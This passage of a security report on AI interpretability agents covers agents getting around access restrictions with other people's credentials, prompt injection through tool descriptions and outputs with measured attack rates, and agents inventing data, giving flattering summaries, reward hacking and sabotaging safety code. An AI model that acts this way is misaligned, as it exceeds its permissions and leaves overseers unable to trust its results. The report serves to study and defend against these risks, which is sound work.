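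Anthropic also monitored most internal use of Mythos 5, and found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, meaning single responses by the model. That figure covers restrictions of every kind, so it isn't a rate of credential misuse, which must be lower if the monitor caught everything. But one experiment can involve hundreds of completions. At a rate just under 0.01%, runs of 500 completions each would produce up to one incident in every 20 runs:

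500 × 0.0001 = 0.05

Anthropic judged that the newer Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. For the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Neither judgement is specifically about credentials.

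In both GitHub cases, the agent had a legitimate task and no permitted way to finish it alone. Opus 4.6 could have asked its user to log in, and Mythos 5 could have reported that the tool was blocked. Both cases come from a company that monitors its own models closely and publishes what it finds, so they don't show that Claude models do this more than others.

### Remedies, with their costs and gaps

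The easiest remedy is to start each session under a new account with no saved logins and only the environment variables it needs. That may be enough when the model is public and the results are unimportant. The stronger measures make most sense when an agent works near private weights or a shared results store.

One option is to give each agent run its own identity, with access to a single checkpoint and results folder. Staff can then see from the logs which run made each request, and can shut out one agent without locking out the researcher who started it. Somebody has to build the system that creates and removes these identities, and researchers lose the convenience of launching agents from their own terminals. Runs will also fail more often because of missing permissions.

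Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't stop it from misusing the rights it has, and offers little protection if the agent can reach someone else's token. Narrower rights could even give the agent more reason to look for one. The laboratory should therefore give the agent a simple way to request access, and someone needs to answer those requests promptly.

Short-lived tokens reduce the value of a leaked credential. A token that lasts ten minutes and permits one upload is useless to someone who finds it in an old transcript. But a long job, such as a two-day training run, has to renew its token many times, and the researcher may lose the results if a renewal fails overnight. Renewal also usually depends on a longer-lived credential, which the laboratory has to keep somewhere the agent can't read.

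A token that lasts ten minutes still gives a program enough time to copy a model. Gemma-2-9B's weights take up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about 15 seconds. A short lifetime therefore protects much better against later reuse than against an agent that acts as soon as it gets the token. Limiting the token to one action matters more against such an agent.

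A credential broker keeps the key away from the agent. The agent sends the broker a request to record a measurement or fetch a file, and the broker checks it against the rules for that run. If the request is allowed, the broker adds the key, calls the service and returns the result. The broker has to run under a different account from the agent, and preferably on a different machine, or the agent's code may be able to read the key from the broker's memory. It also has to remove keys from error messages and replies.

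Brokers can be awkward for researchers. Many libraries read a key from the environment and contact the service directly, so someone has to adapt them or write a replacement for each operation. Large checkpoints may take longer to transfer through a broker. The laboratory also has to patch an additional server, which holds all the keys.

A broker that doesn't identify the run making a request, or doesn't check what that run is allowed to do, is itself a confused deputy. Even with both checks, a broker can't determine whether a permitted request serves a good purpose. For instance, if an agent is allowed to write to the results store, the broker will pass on false measurements as well as true ones.

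Permission to read weights should be separate from permission to write them, because most interpretability experiments never need to change a stored checkpoint. The model process can load the checkpoint with a read-only credential while the agent receives only activations. When an experiment does produce new weights, the agent can save them to a separate area, and a person or an independent program decides whether to add them to the main store. This takes more storage and delays anyone waiting for the new checkpoint. Researchers can reduce the storage by saving only the difference between the old and new weights.

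Read-only access keeps the stored checkpoint intact, but anyone who can read the whole checkpoint can copy it. Read-only access also doesn't protect the copy already loaded in memory from an agent with notebook access.

If all this fails, staff need to revoke credentials quickly, which requires knowing which credentials a run has and who can revoke each one. People hesitate to revoke a broad credential because, according to MCP's guidance, doing so disrupts everything that depends on it. If each run has its own narrow identity, responding to a false alarm disrupts only one experiment.

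The type of token affects how quickly revocation takes effect. Some services accept any token with a valid signature until it expires, without checking with the authorization server whether it has been revoked. This is fast and works even when the authorization server is down, but a revoked token remains usable until it expires. Checking every request with the authorization server prevents this, but adds some delay and another possible point of failure. A laboratory could reserve the stricter check for weights and administrator functions, and rely on short token lifetimes elsewhere.

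Revoking an agent's credential doesn't recover data the agent has already copied. It also leaves active any credential that staff don't know about, such as a colleague's token that the agent picked up or a new account it created with administrator rights. So staff have to search the logs for every credential the agent used or created and replace those too, which can take far longer than cancelling the first one.

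## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An agent with narrow, short-lived credentials can still misuse them if it follows an instruction that an outsider left in something it reads. In this attack, called prompt injection, the researcher asks for something reasonable, but the agent does something else because of text that neither of them wrote. The user is usually the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user tries to get around the model's safeguards.

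### One stream of text

Each time an agent chooses its next step, the harness gives its model a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's standing instructions, the researcher's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. Markers show where each part starts, and developers train models to give the researcher's request priority over text in a tool result. But this priority is only a learned tendency. The same network processes every token, and nothing in it guarantees that the model will treat text in a tool result as data rather than as instructions.

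Some web applications had a similar problem because they pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command, where the database could run it as part of the command. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that the fix works because a query language has a grammar that lets a program separate commands from data. English has no such grammar, so "Ignore the second column" could be a request from the researcher, a note in a colleague's notebook or a line from a text that the model under study is processing, and only the context shows which.

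Narisetty and colleagues also cite measurements showing that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes models separate instructions from data. Security specialists broadly agree that the problem remains open. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

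### Tool descriptions, tool outputs and tools that change

A tool server gives the client a name, a description and a list of parameters for each tool. The client adds these to the model's input so that the model can call the tool when appropriate. If an attacker hides an instruction in the description, the model receives it before calling any tool. The instruction can affect how the agent uses other tools, even if the malicious tool never runs. A reviewer who reads the tool's code but skips its description will miss the attack.

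Hostile text can also arrive in the output of a tool that is working correctly, such as a search function that returns a web page containing an attacker's instructions. Vetting the server doesn't help, because the attacker controls only the content it fetches. Scoped interfaces don't remove this risk either, since they limit what an agent can request but still return text.

A tool can also change after someone has approved it, which Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) call a "rug pull" in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025. A server that offered a random daily fact ran alongside a genuine WhatsApp server. The fact server later changed its description, and the agent used the WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history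 to the attacker. Approving each new tool would not have prevented this, because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

A client can prevent silent changes by recording each description when it is approved and asking for approval again if it changes. Pinning a package's version gives similar protection for a local server whose descriptions are part of the package. Pinning doesn't help with a remote server, because the operator can change the descriptions without the laboratory installing anything.

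### What an interpretability agent has to read

Much of the text an interpretability agent reads comes from people or models that the laboratory doesn't control. To find out what a feature represents, an agent often reads the passages that activate it most strongly in a large text collection. Outsiders may have written these passages, and some will contain instructions even if nobody intended an attack. For a feature that responds to commands, the most useful examples are commands, which the agent has to study without obeying.

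Other researchers may already have used a model to label the features. That model wrote the labels after reading passages from the same kind of collection, though they look like findings. An auditing agent also reads long outputs from the model under study, and whoever trained that model may have influenced those outputs. Agents that share a forum or keep a memory file, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, read text left by other agents or by their own earlier runs.

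Narisetty and colleagues list retrieved documents, file contents, tool results, other agents' outputs and stored memory as untrusted. These categories cover dataset examples, feature labels and the outputs of the model under study, but the list includes no tests of the risks. The closest measurements come from experiments on tool outputs in general. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) put injections into simulated tool results from 53 domains, which included log analysis and running code but not interpretability.

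The evidence about code is more direct. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in copies of real repositories, including two libraries for training language models. They placed injections where an outsider could plausibly write, such as comments, configuration files and proposed code changes. Notebooks contain the same kinds of text. Pluto Security's demonstration showed that an agent can trust a substituted notebook, but it didn't measure how often agents follow instructions in one.

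Research papers can contain instructions aimed at AI systems. Kurakin and colleagues mention authors who put text in their papers instructing AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. An agent that searches the literature before each experiment could encounter such text, even though it was meant for reviewers.

Error messages are a difficult case because they often contain instructions that the agent should follow, such as to install a missing package. An agent that ignored every instruction in an error message would be safer but much worse at fixing its own code. Huang and colleagues list pasted logs and terminal output among the risks for one coding agent but do not test them.

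### Tests of tool poisoning in seven clients

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested how seven MCP clients handled poisoned tool descriptions, and published the results in March 2026. They ran a malicious server on an isolated machine, connected each client to it and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. Each of four tools had a description meant to make the agent do something else: read sensitive files, record the user's activity, create a misleading link, or download and run a script.

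A result counted as unsafe if the attack succeeded without detection, partial if the attack met some limit or warning, and safe if the client or its model prevented it.

| Client | Sensitive files | Activity log | Misleading link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
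| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe. Four of the unsafe results came from Cursor, which matters to interpretability researchers because Tan and colleagues used it as one of their harnesses.

Some of the safe results are weak evidence of resistance to injection. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where Huang and colleagues considered clickable links impossible. The script test is also hard to interpret, because Cursor and Cline ran the script when "explicitly instructed" and may partly have been obeying the user. Huang and colleagues rank Cline as one of the two most secure clients because it gave clear warnings, but four other clients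 had three safe results and no unsafe ones.

The tests can't cleanly separate the effect of the client from that of its model. In a companion paper, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, on the grounds that they used the same model in every client except Gemini CLI. But the March study lists Claude Opus 4 for Langflow, several default models for Cursor and a second model for Cline. Many of the safe results came from the model refusing, so a different model might have changed them. Neither paper reports how many times each test was repeated, which matters because a model can refuse once and comply the next time.

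The findings about the clients' own checks are more reliable. Five of the seven clients didn't check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partially. Huang and colleagues judged sandboxing from documentation and didn't test it. The clients may have changed in the year since November 2025, so a laboratory choosing one now should rerun the tests on the current version with the model it plans to use.

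The companion paper also summarises two larger studies by other researchers. One examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. The other, MCPTox, ran 1,312 malicious test cases based on 45 live servers against 20 agents. Attacks succeeded up to 72.8% of the time, and every agent refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Those agents used older models, and newer ones resist injection much better.

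### How often injections succeed against 2026 agents

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models from late 2025. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on coding agents succeeded least often, at 2.5% across all models, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools.

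Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so real attackers would often have less success. But even a low success rate per attempt can leave many scenarios vulnerable, and Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of 37. The attacks that succeeded against it also worked on every other model, 44–81% of the time, which suggests that they exploited a weakness common to language models rather than a quirk of one company's training.

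Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has since built a benchmark from the attacks that transferred best between models. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, the rate was 9.2% with 15 attempts. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often when it was operating a computer through its screen, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

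These are very good results, but the attacks targeted other models, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well Fable 5.1 would resist someone working specifically to defeat it. Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets in the competitions, because the attacks are often tailored to their targets.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested attackers that adapt. Their attacking system had eight teams of two agents, which shared notes and each got 20 chances to test an injection. After each test, an agent saw how the target reacted and could revise its text. The goal in each of 100 scenarios was to make the target call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request.

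| Target model | Attack succeeded within 150 tests | Attack succeeded within 320 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The attacker in these tests was itself Gemini 4 Argon. When weaker models attacked Argon, they succeeded in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 tests. A model's resistance therefore depends on how capable its attackers are, and last year's score may overstate how well it will resist next year's attacks.

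Google DeepMind switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so Google's products should do better than the table suggests. The results also differ from Gray Swan's because Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless actions, so a model couldn't protect itself by recognising that an action was dangerous. Their numbers may be a better guide to the risk to research results, because many actions that would spoil an experiment, such as measuring the wrong layer, don't look malicious.

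An outsider usually can't try an attack hundreds of times on a laboratory's agent and watch how it responds. But many laboratories run their agents on models that anyone can use, so an attacker can practise on the same model. Some laboratories choose a model with downloadable weights so that private data never leaves their machines. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but the three such models in the table had almost no resistance to adaptive attacks.

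Persistence helps an attacker less than simple arithmetic suggests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The lower measured rate means attempts are not independent, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. A laboratory that learns which of its tasks are easiest to attack can concentrate its defences there.

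### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions and continue with the user's request. SecurityWeek reports that Google did this for Gemini 2.5 by using an automated attacker to generate injections in realistic scenarios, then training the model to give the answer it would have given without them. A laboratory gets this protection without extra work, but only if it chooses a model whose developer has done this training well.

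Training works best on attacks similar to those the model has seen. Narisetty and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including special training and filters. Most had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Training on more attacks doesn't always help. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection can contain the same attack many times over.

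Filters are separate programs that check either the text an agent is about to read or the action it is about to take. In Claude Code, Anthropic uses one filter to check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction and another to block tool calls that look dangerous. Combining them makes sense because the second can catch a dangerous-looking action caused by text that looked innocent to the first. But a harmful action that looks harmless may get past both, and a filter that uses a language model is itself vulnerable to injection.

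A detector can score well on some benchmarks and still miss many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of Attention Tracker, which separated attacks from ordinary text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another. A trivial change to those attacks made it miss all of them.

Filters are likely to cause more false alarms in interpretability research than in office work. An agent studying how a model represents commands, or auditing a model for weakness to injection, has to read text that resembles an attack. Hugging Face's investigators had the same trouble with commercial safeguards in July. A filter can also change which model runs the task. In the Gray Swan tests, about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 because a hacking classifier triggered. Those scenarios were deliberately hostile, so ordinary research should cause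 fewer fallbacks, but a researcher comparing runs would need to know when one happened.

### Approval by a person

Some clients ask a person to approve risky actions. The Hacker News (2025) lists such a confirmation step among Google's defences for Gemini. Confirmation can work well for rare and serious actions, such as deleting a checkpoint, because the person knows what they asked for, so an injected action will often look out of place.

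But the person approving an action has to see all of it. According to the companion paper to the seven-client study, Claude Desktop and Cline showed every parameter in their approval windows, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values, so stolen data in one of them could be out of view. Cursor read sensitive files after the user approved a tool, without warning them of the risk. The seven-client tests give no rate at which people catch injected actions, so they show ways approval can fail but not how much protection it provides.

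Approval also takes time. If an agent makes 500 tool calls in a night and a person needs 20 seconds to check each, checking them all takes nearly three hours, and most people would stop reading carefully long before the end. A laboratory would do better to require approval only for the few actions with lasting consequences, such as changing shared weights or sending data outside.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

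Other defences limit what the agent can do if an injection fools the model. They place an ordinary program between the agent and its tools, and the program applies fixed rules that no text the agent reads can change.

CaMeL, a research system from Google, uses one model to write a plan from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives, so an injection can't add a step to the plan. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted text, and an injection can still corrupt those values. A program then carries out the plan and records where each value came from, so it can refuse to send private data to an address that came from a web page.

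An interpretability experiment could work in a similar way. Suppose a researcher wants to sort 1,000 features by subject. The plan is to fetch the examples that activate each feature most strongly, have a model without tools choose one subject from a fixed list, and store the choice. A hostile passage in the examples could make the model choose the wrong subject for that feature. It couldn't make the system fetch a checkpoint or contact a website, because the plan contains no such step. But if the model could write a free-text label, the label might contain an instruction to the next agent that reads it.

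Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with which arguments. A language model can write the rules, which saves work but gives an attacker something to target. Another system, RTBAS, tracks where information came from and uses this to check tool calls.

| Defence | Measured protection | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
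| Training the model | Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time with 15 fixed attempts on Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), and 34% with 320 adaptive tests on Gemini 4 Argon (Kurakin and colleagues) | Little extra work for the laboratory, but a narrower choice of models |
| Filters | One detector missed 69% of attacks on one benchmark (Narisetty and colleagues) | False alarms, and sometimes a switch to a weaker model |
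| Approval by a person | The seven-client tests give examples of failure but no rate | Staff time and interrupted runs |
| CaMeL | No successful injections of the kinds it was designed to stop | 77% of tasks completed under attack, against 84% without it, and about 2.8 times as many tokens |
| Progent | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Someone has to write and maintain the rules |
| RTBAS | Blocks unsafe tool calls by tracking information | About 2% of usefulness |

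The figures for CaMeL and Progent come from their developers' tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with a fixed set of injections. Narisetty and colleagues warn that training and filters also once looked strong on fixed tests, so they tested Progent against an attack written with knowledge of the defence. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

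This evidence is encouraging but limited. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and old model, and the researchers wrote only one type of adapted attack by hand. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a security company, though they describe the limits plainly. A fixed rule should still be harder to defeat than a classifier, because the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule permits and can't just reword the text.

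Designs that fix the plan in advance lose more usefulness in research than the benchmark suggests, because exploratory research depends on letting results determine the next step. If an agent sees that a feature responds to tax forms, it should be free to try invoices next, even though the idea came from untrusted text. A strict version of CaMeL would suit the sorting task above but not an open-ended search. Rules like Progent's suit a search better because they can let the agent choose any text to test while limiting it to one model and one measuring function.

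None of these designs protects the agent's written conclusions. An agent that makes only permitted calls can still read in a passage that a feature is harmless and repeat that in its report.

### Why removing permissions helps after an injection succeeds

Suppose p is the chance that an injection succeeds during a run, and D is the worst damage the agent could do with its permissions. The expected damage is then at most:

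p × D

Training and filters make an injection less likely to succeed, but an attacker can raise the odds again by trying more often or using a better model. Removing permissions limits the damage an injection can do, however persuasive the injected text is. Even if every injection succeeds, an agent that can only read activations from a public model can't leak a private checkpoint. This is why security engineers recommend least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task needs.

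An injected instruction can make an agent leak private data only if the agent reads the hostile text, has access to the data and can send it out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. Interpretability agents can rarely avoid untrusted text, so a laboratory usually has to block either their access to private data or their means of sending it out.

One defense is to split the work between two agents. The first has web access, reads papers and proposes experiments, but can't reach the private model. The second runs the experiments on that model without web access. The proposals are still untrusted text, and a hostile paper could influence the second agent through them. But that agent couldn't send out what it found unless a shared service gave it a way to, as OpenAI's package server did in July. This setup is slower because the second agent can't look up an unfamiliar error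 or method itself.

A harness can also withdraw permissions during a run. Narisetty and colleagues relate this to a 1970s security model by Kenneth Biba, in which a program that reads untrusted data loses the right to change trusted data. An agent could start with permission to edit a shared notebook and lose it after opening its first web page. Many interpretability agents would lose it within minutes, because the dataset examples they read are also untrusted. The laboratory could instead have such agents write to a separate area for review, as it might with new weights.

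An agent's permissions have to be assessed together, because harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. Permission to read a private file and permission to post a progress report may each seem safe, but an agent with both can put the file's contents in the report. Kurakin and colleagues give the risk of harmful combinations as a reason for testing injections with harmless goals.

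## Changed models, false results and altered logs

An agent can report a false result even if no outsider has misled it. People may release a model or change how they train one based on what a research system reports. A false result is easy to overlook because nothing crashes and no data leaves the laboratory.

### Four causes of the same wrong number

Suppose an agent reports that switching off one feature halves a model's flattery, but the feature actually has nothing to do with flattery. The results file lists the feature, the layer, and a flattery rate of 40% with the feature on and 20% with it off.

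The agent may have made an honest error, such as accidentally using different prompts for the two measurements. Or it may have been over-optimistic, testing 20 features and reporting only the one that seemed to work. If each irrelevant feature has a 5% chance of looking useful, the chance that at least one of the 20 does is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Reward hacking could produce the same file. If the laboratory had asked for a 50% reduction, the agent could have chosen its prompts after seeing which ones gave the lowest rates. Finally, the agent could have sabotaged the research by deliberately leading the researchers to a wrong conclusion, perhaps to draw attention away from the feature that really causes flattery.

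The results file looks the same in all four cases. They differ in what the agent did before writing the file and what it knew at the time. A complete log would show the 19 features the agent left out. But it might not show whether the agent used mismatched prompts by accident or on purpose, because the actions are the same either way. The agent's written reasoning could help, if it is honest and complete.

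The laboratory has to withdraw the finding whatever the cause. An honest error may affect only one experiment, but evidence of sabotage would cast doubt on everything the agent has done.

### From the weights to the written conclusion

A finding depends on a chain of evidence, from the model's weights to what the agent writes about them. The table shows how tampering at each link could affect the flattery result.

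| Link | Tampering | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone changes the model before the measurement | The result describes a different model from the one named in the report |
| Inputs | Someone replaces difficult prompts with easy ones | The reduction appears only on the chosen prompts |
| Code | The program switches off something other than the named feature | The number is real but has the wrong label |
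| Scorer | Someone narrows the definition of flattery | The rate falls although the model behaves as before |
| Logs | Failed runs disappear, or false outputs appear | A lucky result looks typical and reviewers can't trace it |
| Written conclusion | The summary claims more than the data support | Readers believe something nobody has tested |

A finding can be wrong even if every later step is sound. For example, an audit could clear a dangerous model because the agent tested a repaired copy.

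An exaggerated conclusion is the easiest fault to catch, because a reader only has to compare it with the data. Tampering with the logs doesn't change the measurement, but it can hide tampering at any other step.

### Invented data and flattering summaries

Goodfire found that its research agents were biased towards good news. When a bug prevented an agent from producing final results, the agent sometimes made up data. In one example from Goodfire, an agent can't download a dataset, so it draws a figure showing the trend it expects. The agent may admit this in its reasoning, but someone who sees only the figure could think it shows measured data.

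Agents also described poor results in flattering terms. For example, they wrote summaries that emphasised the one input in 100 that worked, and called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct items that a method finds with the share of its finds that are correct, so 0.5 is often a weak result. Agents also mistook bugs for breakthroughs, accepting 100% accuracy when an experienced researcher would have suspected an error.

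Software developers can run tests to see whether a program works. Goodfire points out that research has no equivalent, so an agent has trouble telling when an experiment is finished, whether the result is right, or when to accept that an idea has failed.

Goodfire's partial remedy is a critic agent that reviews the work as it happens or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire doesn't measure how often agents make these mistakes or how many a critic catches. Both models are more than a year old, and newer agents may well do better. A critic should still see the raw outputs, because it can't notice a result that a summary leaves out if it reads only the summary.

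Goodfire says unreviewed experiments are less of a burden than unreviewed software, because researchers can work on related questions in the meantime. This holds only if nobody relies on the unreviewed results. On a shared forum like the one Chen and colleagues used, other agents may build on a result before a person has read it.

### When the agent already knows the answer

Even a correct answer may be poor evidence that an agent did the research properly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what individual parts of a model do. Most of these parts were attention heads, which move information between tokens. The researchers used GPT-5 to compare the agent's explanations with published ones for six tasks.

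Memory of published answers may help explain why the agent seemed competitive with human experts. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one task without letting it run experiments, it named the specific heads involved and described what they did. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the published answer. During the experiments, the agent never said that it recognised the task, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper, so readers of its report had little reason to suspect that it already knew the answer.

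To test whether the agent was using its measurements at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled versions:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent saw the true results, and at α = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. An agent that relied entirely on memory would do equally well at any α. Accuracy fell substantially once α rose above 0.7, so memory can't fully explain the agent's performance. Accuracy hardly fell at lower values, either because the agent remembered the answer or because it could still see the pattern. A laboratory could run this test on its own agents. If an agent reaches the same conclusion from meaningless data, its real measurements didn't support it.

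Some of the published explanations were doubtful too. One study had described an attention head as attending to the previous token, but across 150 other examples that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this could lose marks for a correct answer. The scores also didn't reflect how the agent worked. A model that interpreted a fixed set of results in a single step scored about as well as the agent, which designed its own experiments to test its hypotheses.

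Haklay and colleagues suggest another check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings of heads were better than random ones on average but worse than those of human experts. The check can support a claim that two heads work alike, but it can't confirm the agent's description of what they do.

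### Cheating without being asked

Agents seem to cheat most when they control both the research and the evidence for it. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 tasks and neither suggested nor forbade cheating. The models cheated in 2.9% of attempts at narrow tasks, such as writing a fast program, and in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research.

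In one open-ended task, agents had to certify a model's quality. Every agent that attempted it wrote its own evaluation and graded itself. When a later experiment permitted cheating on this task, twelve agents reported scores of about 0.85 for a model that scored 0.46 on data the agents hadn't seen.

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in only 2.4% of their agents' attempts. The tasks and definitions differed too much for a direct comparison, but the separate evaluator and the code monitor probably helped keep the rate low.

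In the 51 runs where Huang and colleagues could identify when cheating first became visible, the median point was 71% of the way through the run. A reviewer who samples only the start of each run would miss much of the cheating. Agents often began cheating after noticing something about the scoring, such as exposed answers.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which honest code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, but agents could report the fault.

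Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence that told teams their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. A laboratory could easily include such a sentence without meaning to encourage cheating.

When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped, but did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They had learned a method that passed the test, even though the reviewer had rejected it.

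Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting each task with a new agent should therefore help, though a laboratory should still check the notes.

Vaid also built networks in which each of 256 agents could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating that occurs in groups on one problem may not occur on another.

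Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one test, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to two. But when the cheat was already accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

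Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the rates may not apply to interpretability. But the results are a good reason to check work before other agents can see it. If a laboratory finds a cheat in a shared forum, it should remove the entry, because a "rejected" label leaves the method visible.

### Does learning to cheat lead to sabotage?

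In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat during training had also sabotaged safety research. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. When they later asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. The Decoder doesn't report how often this happened.

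Further safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming work. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed worked better. It still cheated but showed much less of the other bad behaviour. Strict warnings against cheating had the opposite effect. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage.

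Later studies have reproduced parts of this. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models consistently learned to cheat, but broader misalignment varied greatly between models and tests. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, where only the runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned. One of their tests gave the model a chance to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system based on interpretability, but they did not test sabotage of research code.

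Two other attempts looked for research sabotage and found none. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b to cheat on many kinds of programming tasks. Both models scored about zero on Anthropic's original six tests, including the one for sabotage, with one exception. Kimi sometimes failed a test about disrupting a monitor, as it had before training. Unlike Anthropic, Yudelson and Ivanov let the models discover the cheats themselves. They suspect this difference matters, but their training may also have been too weak to produce the effect.

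In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. But it behaved well in tests without a clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence of research sabotage.

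In these studies, the evidence that training on hackable tasks makes models attack their scorers is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them sabotage research. An interpretability laboratory should therefore worry first about agents that work towards a score and can access whatever produces it.

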